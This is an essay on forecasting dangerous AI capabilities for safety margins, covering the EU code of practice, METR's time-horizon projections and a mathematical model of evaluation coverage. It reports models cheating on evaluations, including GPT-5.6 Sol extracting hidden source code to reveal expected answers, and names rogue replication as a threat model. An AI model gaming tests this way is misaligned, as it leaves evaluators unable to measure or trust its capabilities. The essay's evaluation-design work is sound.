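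Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define tiers for each severe risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

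The code also requires a safety margin when a company judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the test, weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The code does not specify the margin's size or a forecasting method, so a straight line fitted to four results and a survey of experts could both qualify. Because the margin must account for past accuracy, companies have a reason to keep and score their old forecasts.

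### When a trend can stand in for a test

Developers can compare a new model with an older one instead of running a full test if the new model is no stronger. The Frontier Model Forum describes two such cases. In one, the new model does consistently worse than a model that was safe to release without safeguards. In the other, it does about as well as a model that specific safeguards made safe, and the developer will apply similar safeguards again. Experts still need to check for narrow skills that general benchmarks miss. Developers can't use this method to clear a new model that is stronger than every model already tested.

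METR went further in 2025 and used a trend to judge the danger of models that did not yet exist. In August it concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to AI that sped up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain and defend the resources to run independently of people. METR defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. This definition did not indicate how long the conclusion would hold, since a larger improvement might come within weeks.

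METR changed the method in November, in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To avoid circularity, it forecast for the next six months instead of for a given amount of improvement. The model's measured 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times. For each sample, it estimated the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models, then extended the trend. It started each projection 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

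The calculation gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable versions of it would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours would be too short to pose either danger. It expected a further margin because agents usually do worse in real work than on benchmarks. The conclusion depended on the trend not breaking and on statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified.

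| Model | 50% horizon | If cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's worst case for OpenAI, April 2026 | 13 h 25 min | – |
| GPT-5.4, April 2026 | about 5.7 h | about 13 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 h | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | about 11.3 h | over 270 h |

OpenAI's models stayed within the projection. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public list on 10 April 2026, and gentic.news gives its horizon as about 5.7 hours. That is about one doubling since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whereas the worst case allowed for 2.3. Even when cheating is counted as success, the horizon was just below the worst-case limit.

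The margin was much thinner for the industry as a whole. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the worst-case figure two months before the date set for that figure, and the top of the model's wide interval was far above it. METR had made no claim about Anthropic's models, but a government that took the report as reassurance about frontier AI in general would have overestimated its margin.

The forecast also depended on its starting point. METR found seven flawed tasks in its suite and 14 runs in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated. Leaving out the flawed tasks and counting the cheating runs as successes would have raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR still considered the higher figure far from concerning. But if the worst case had risen in the same proportion, it would have been about 26 hours, above the 20-hour limit.

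METR could also hardly have confirmed that a later model was below 20 hours. It calculated the longest horizon its suite could measure by combining the best result from any model on each task. This gave about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the flawed tasks, so the worst case was already near the limit of the test. A forecast used as a safety margin should come with a test that can still show whether a model has used up the margin.

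This problem became serious with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded the runs with cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lower estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

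After the test of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied partly on the long-term trend, along with benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This was reasonable in the circumstances, but it meant using the trend to interpret a result that should have tested it. Later checks of the trend should therefore treat GPT-5.6 Sol as a missing result, not as confirmation.

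By September 2026, METR (2026) was considering whether an existing model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research. It thought this unlikely but was uncertain. In November 2025, it had been more confident in ruling out even a tenfold speed-up in AI research six months ahead, for models that followed the trend.

### Where to spend a testing budget

Evaluators can only find abilities that they test for, so their estimate of how dangerous a model is tends to be too low. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this with a mathematical model. They place all dangerous abilities on one scale of severity. The test sensitivity, r, measures how well the tests cover each level of the scale, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the AI model's true level is Y, the probability that the estimate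 is no higher than some lower level x is:

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ₓ^Y r(u) du)

The integral adds up the test sensitivity between x and Y. If sensitivity is k at every level, the integral is k(Y − x), and the estimate is eventually too low by 1/k on average. The formula assumes that tests never give false positives, meaning that a model always fails a test that targets a level above its true one.

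Bova and colleagues' illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The table shows the chance that evaluators still haven't detected that AI crossed the threshold when it reaches level 10, for weak tests (k = 0.5) and strong ones (k = 2).

| Where the tests are | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity at every level | 8% | almost 0% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 9% |
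| Sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6, then normal | 12% | almost 0% |

When tests are equally sensitive at every level, evaluators who detect the crossing do so an average of 1.5 levels late with weak tests and 0.5 levels late with strong ones. Ending the series of tests soon after the threshold is risky because it leaves evaluators few levels at which to notice that a model has crossed it. If the threshold is above level 6, where the good tests end, evaluators have a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing, even with strong tests at the lower levels.

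Although the bottom row looks safe, those evaluators would know little about models below the threshold, so they wouldn't see danger rising towards it. They might cut spending because nothing seemed to be happening, and they would detect the crossing about one level later. If evaluators instead spend everything on tests close to current abilities, each estimate is somewhat too low, and using it to choose the next tests sets those too low as well. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the current frontier and more severe dangers.

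Under their formula, evaluators whose budget buys four units of sensitivity have a 2% chance of missing a model that has passed through the level just above the threshold if they spend all four units on that level. If they move two units to the level just below the threshold, the chance of a miss rises to 14%, but when a model reaches the threshold they have an 86% chance of knowing that it is at least within one level of it. In the example with an 8-hour threshold, this split would mean building some tasks of 4 to 8 hours and some of 8 to 16 hours while the best model's horizon is still 2 hours.

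Starting early also saves money. Evaluators who start late have less time to build the same tests and know less about how fast danger is rising, so they are more likely to build the wrong ones. Bova and colleagues also suggest that, before running a new test, evaluators record which results they would expect if their current estimate is right and which they would expect if it is too low.

Evaluators can't yet use the model to split a real budget, because nobody has measured r for an actual set of tests. Bova and colleagues considered evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and found r too difficult to infer. The assumption of no false positives also fails when an AI system cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the formula shows how poor coverage can distort a trend. If hard tests become scarcer at higher levels, the shortfall grows, and progress seems to slow while the danger keeps rising at the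 same rate.

### False alarms and late warnings

Adding safeguards early takes staff time and blocks some legitimate work, and delaying a release loses revenue. False alarms can also make people less willing to believe the next warning. Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators working to a tight deadline may dismiss early signs of danger as false positives. But a late warning can do much more harm, especially if people have already downloaded the model.

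If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L, they are worth building when the probability of crossing the threshold without them exceeds C/L. If the loss is 20 times the cost, that means a probability above 5%. Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 8 hours, and the forecast of the horizon at the next test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one doubling. The chance of exceeding 8 hours then reaches 5% when the central forecast is 2.6 hours. The developer should build the safeguards at a forecast of 1.6 hours if the loss is 100 times the cost, and at 8 hours if it is only twice the cost. People who agree about the trend can therefore want very different safety margins if they disagree about the ratio of loss to cost.

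Developers rarely know these costs well enough to calculate a margin this way. They could instead adopt a fixed rule, such as building safeguards once the measured horizon reaches a quarter of the threshold. A quarter is arbitrary, though, since there is no basis in the data for choosing it over a third or a tenth. The rule also gives developers less time as progress speeds up, because the horizon always has two doublings left and each doubling happens faster.

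A fitted curve contains arbitrary choices too, such as its starting date and shape, which are harder for outsiders to notice. Forecasters can refit a curve after each surprise, as AISI did with its cyber trend. Refitting improves the next forecast, but it makes the old curve's failure easy to forget, because the new curve passes closer to the result the old one missed. If a model passes a fixed mark before the safeguards are ready, nobody can move the mark afterwards without others noticing.

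That is a good reason to use the curve to choose the size of the margin, then publish the margin as a fixed rule with a review date. The rule must also specify how to score the test. If the mark were 20 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below it, at 11.3 hours, if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, but far above it, at 71 hours, if METR left those runs out.
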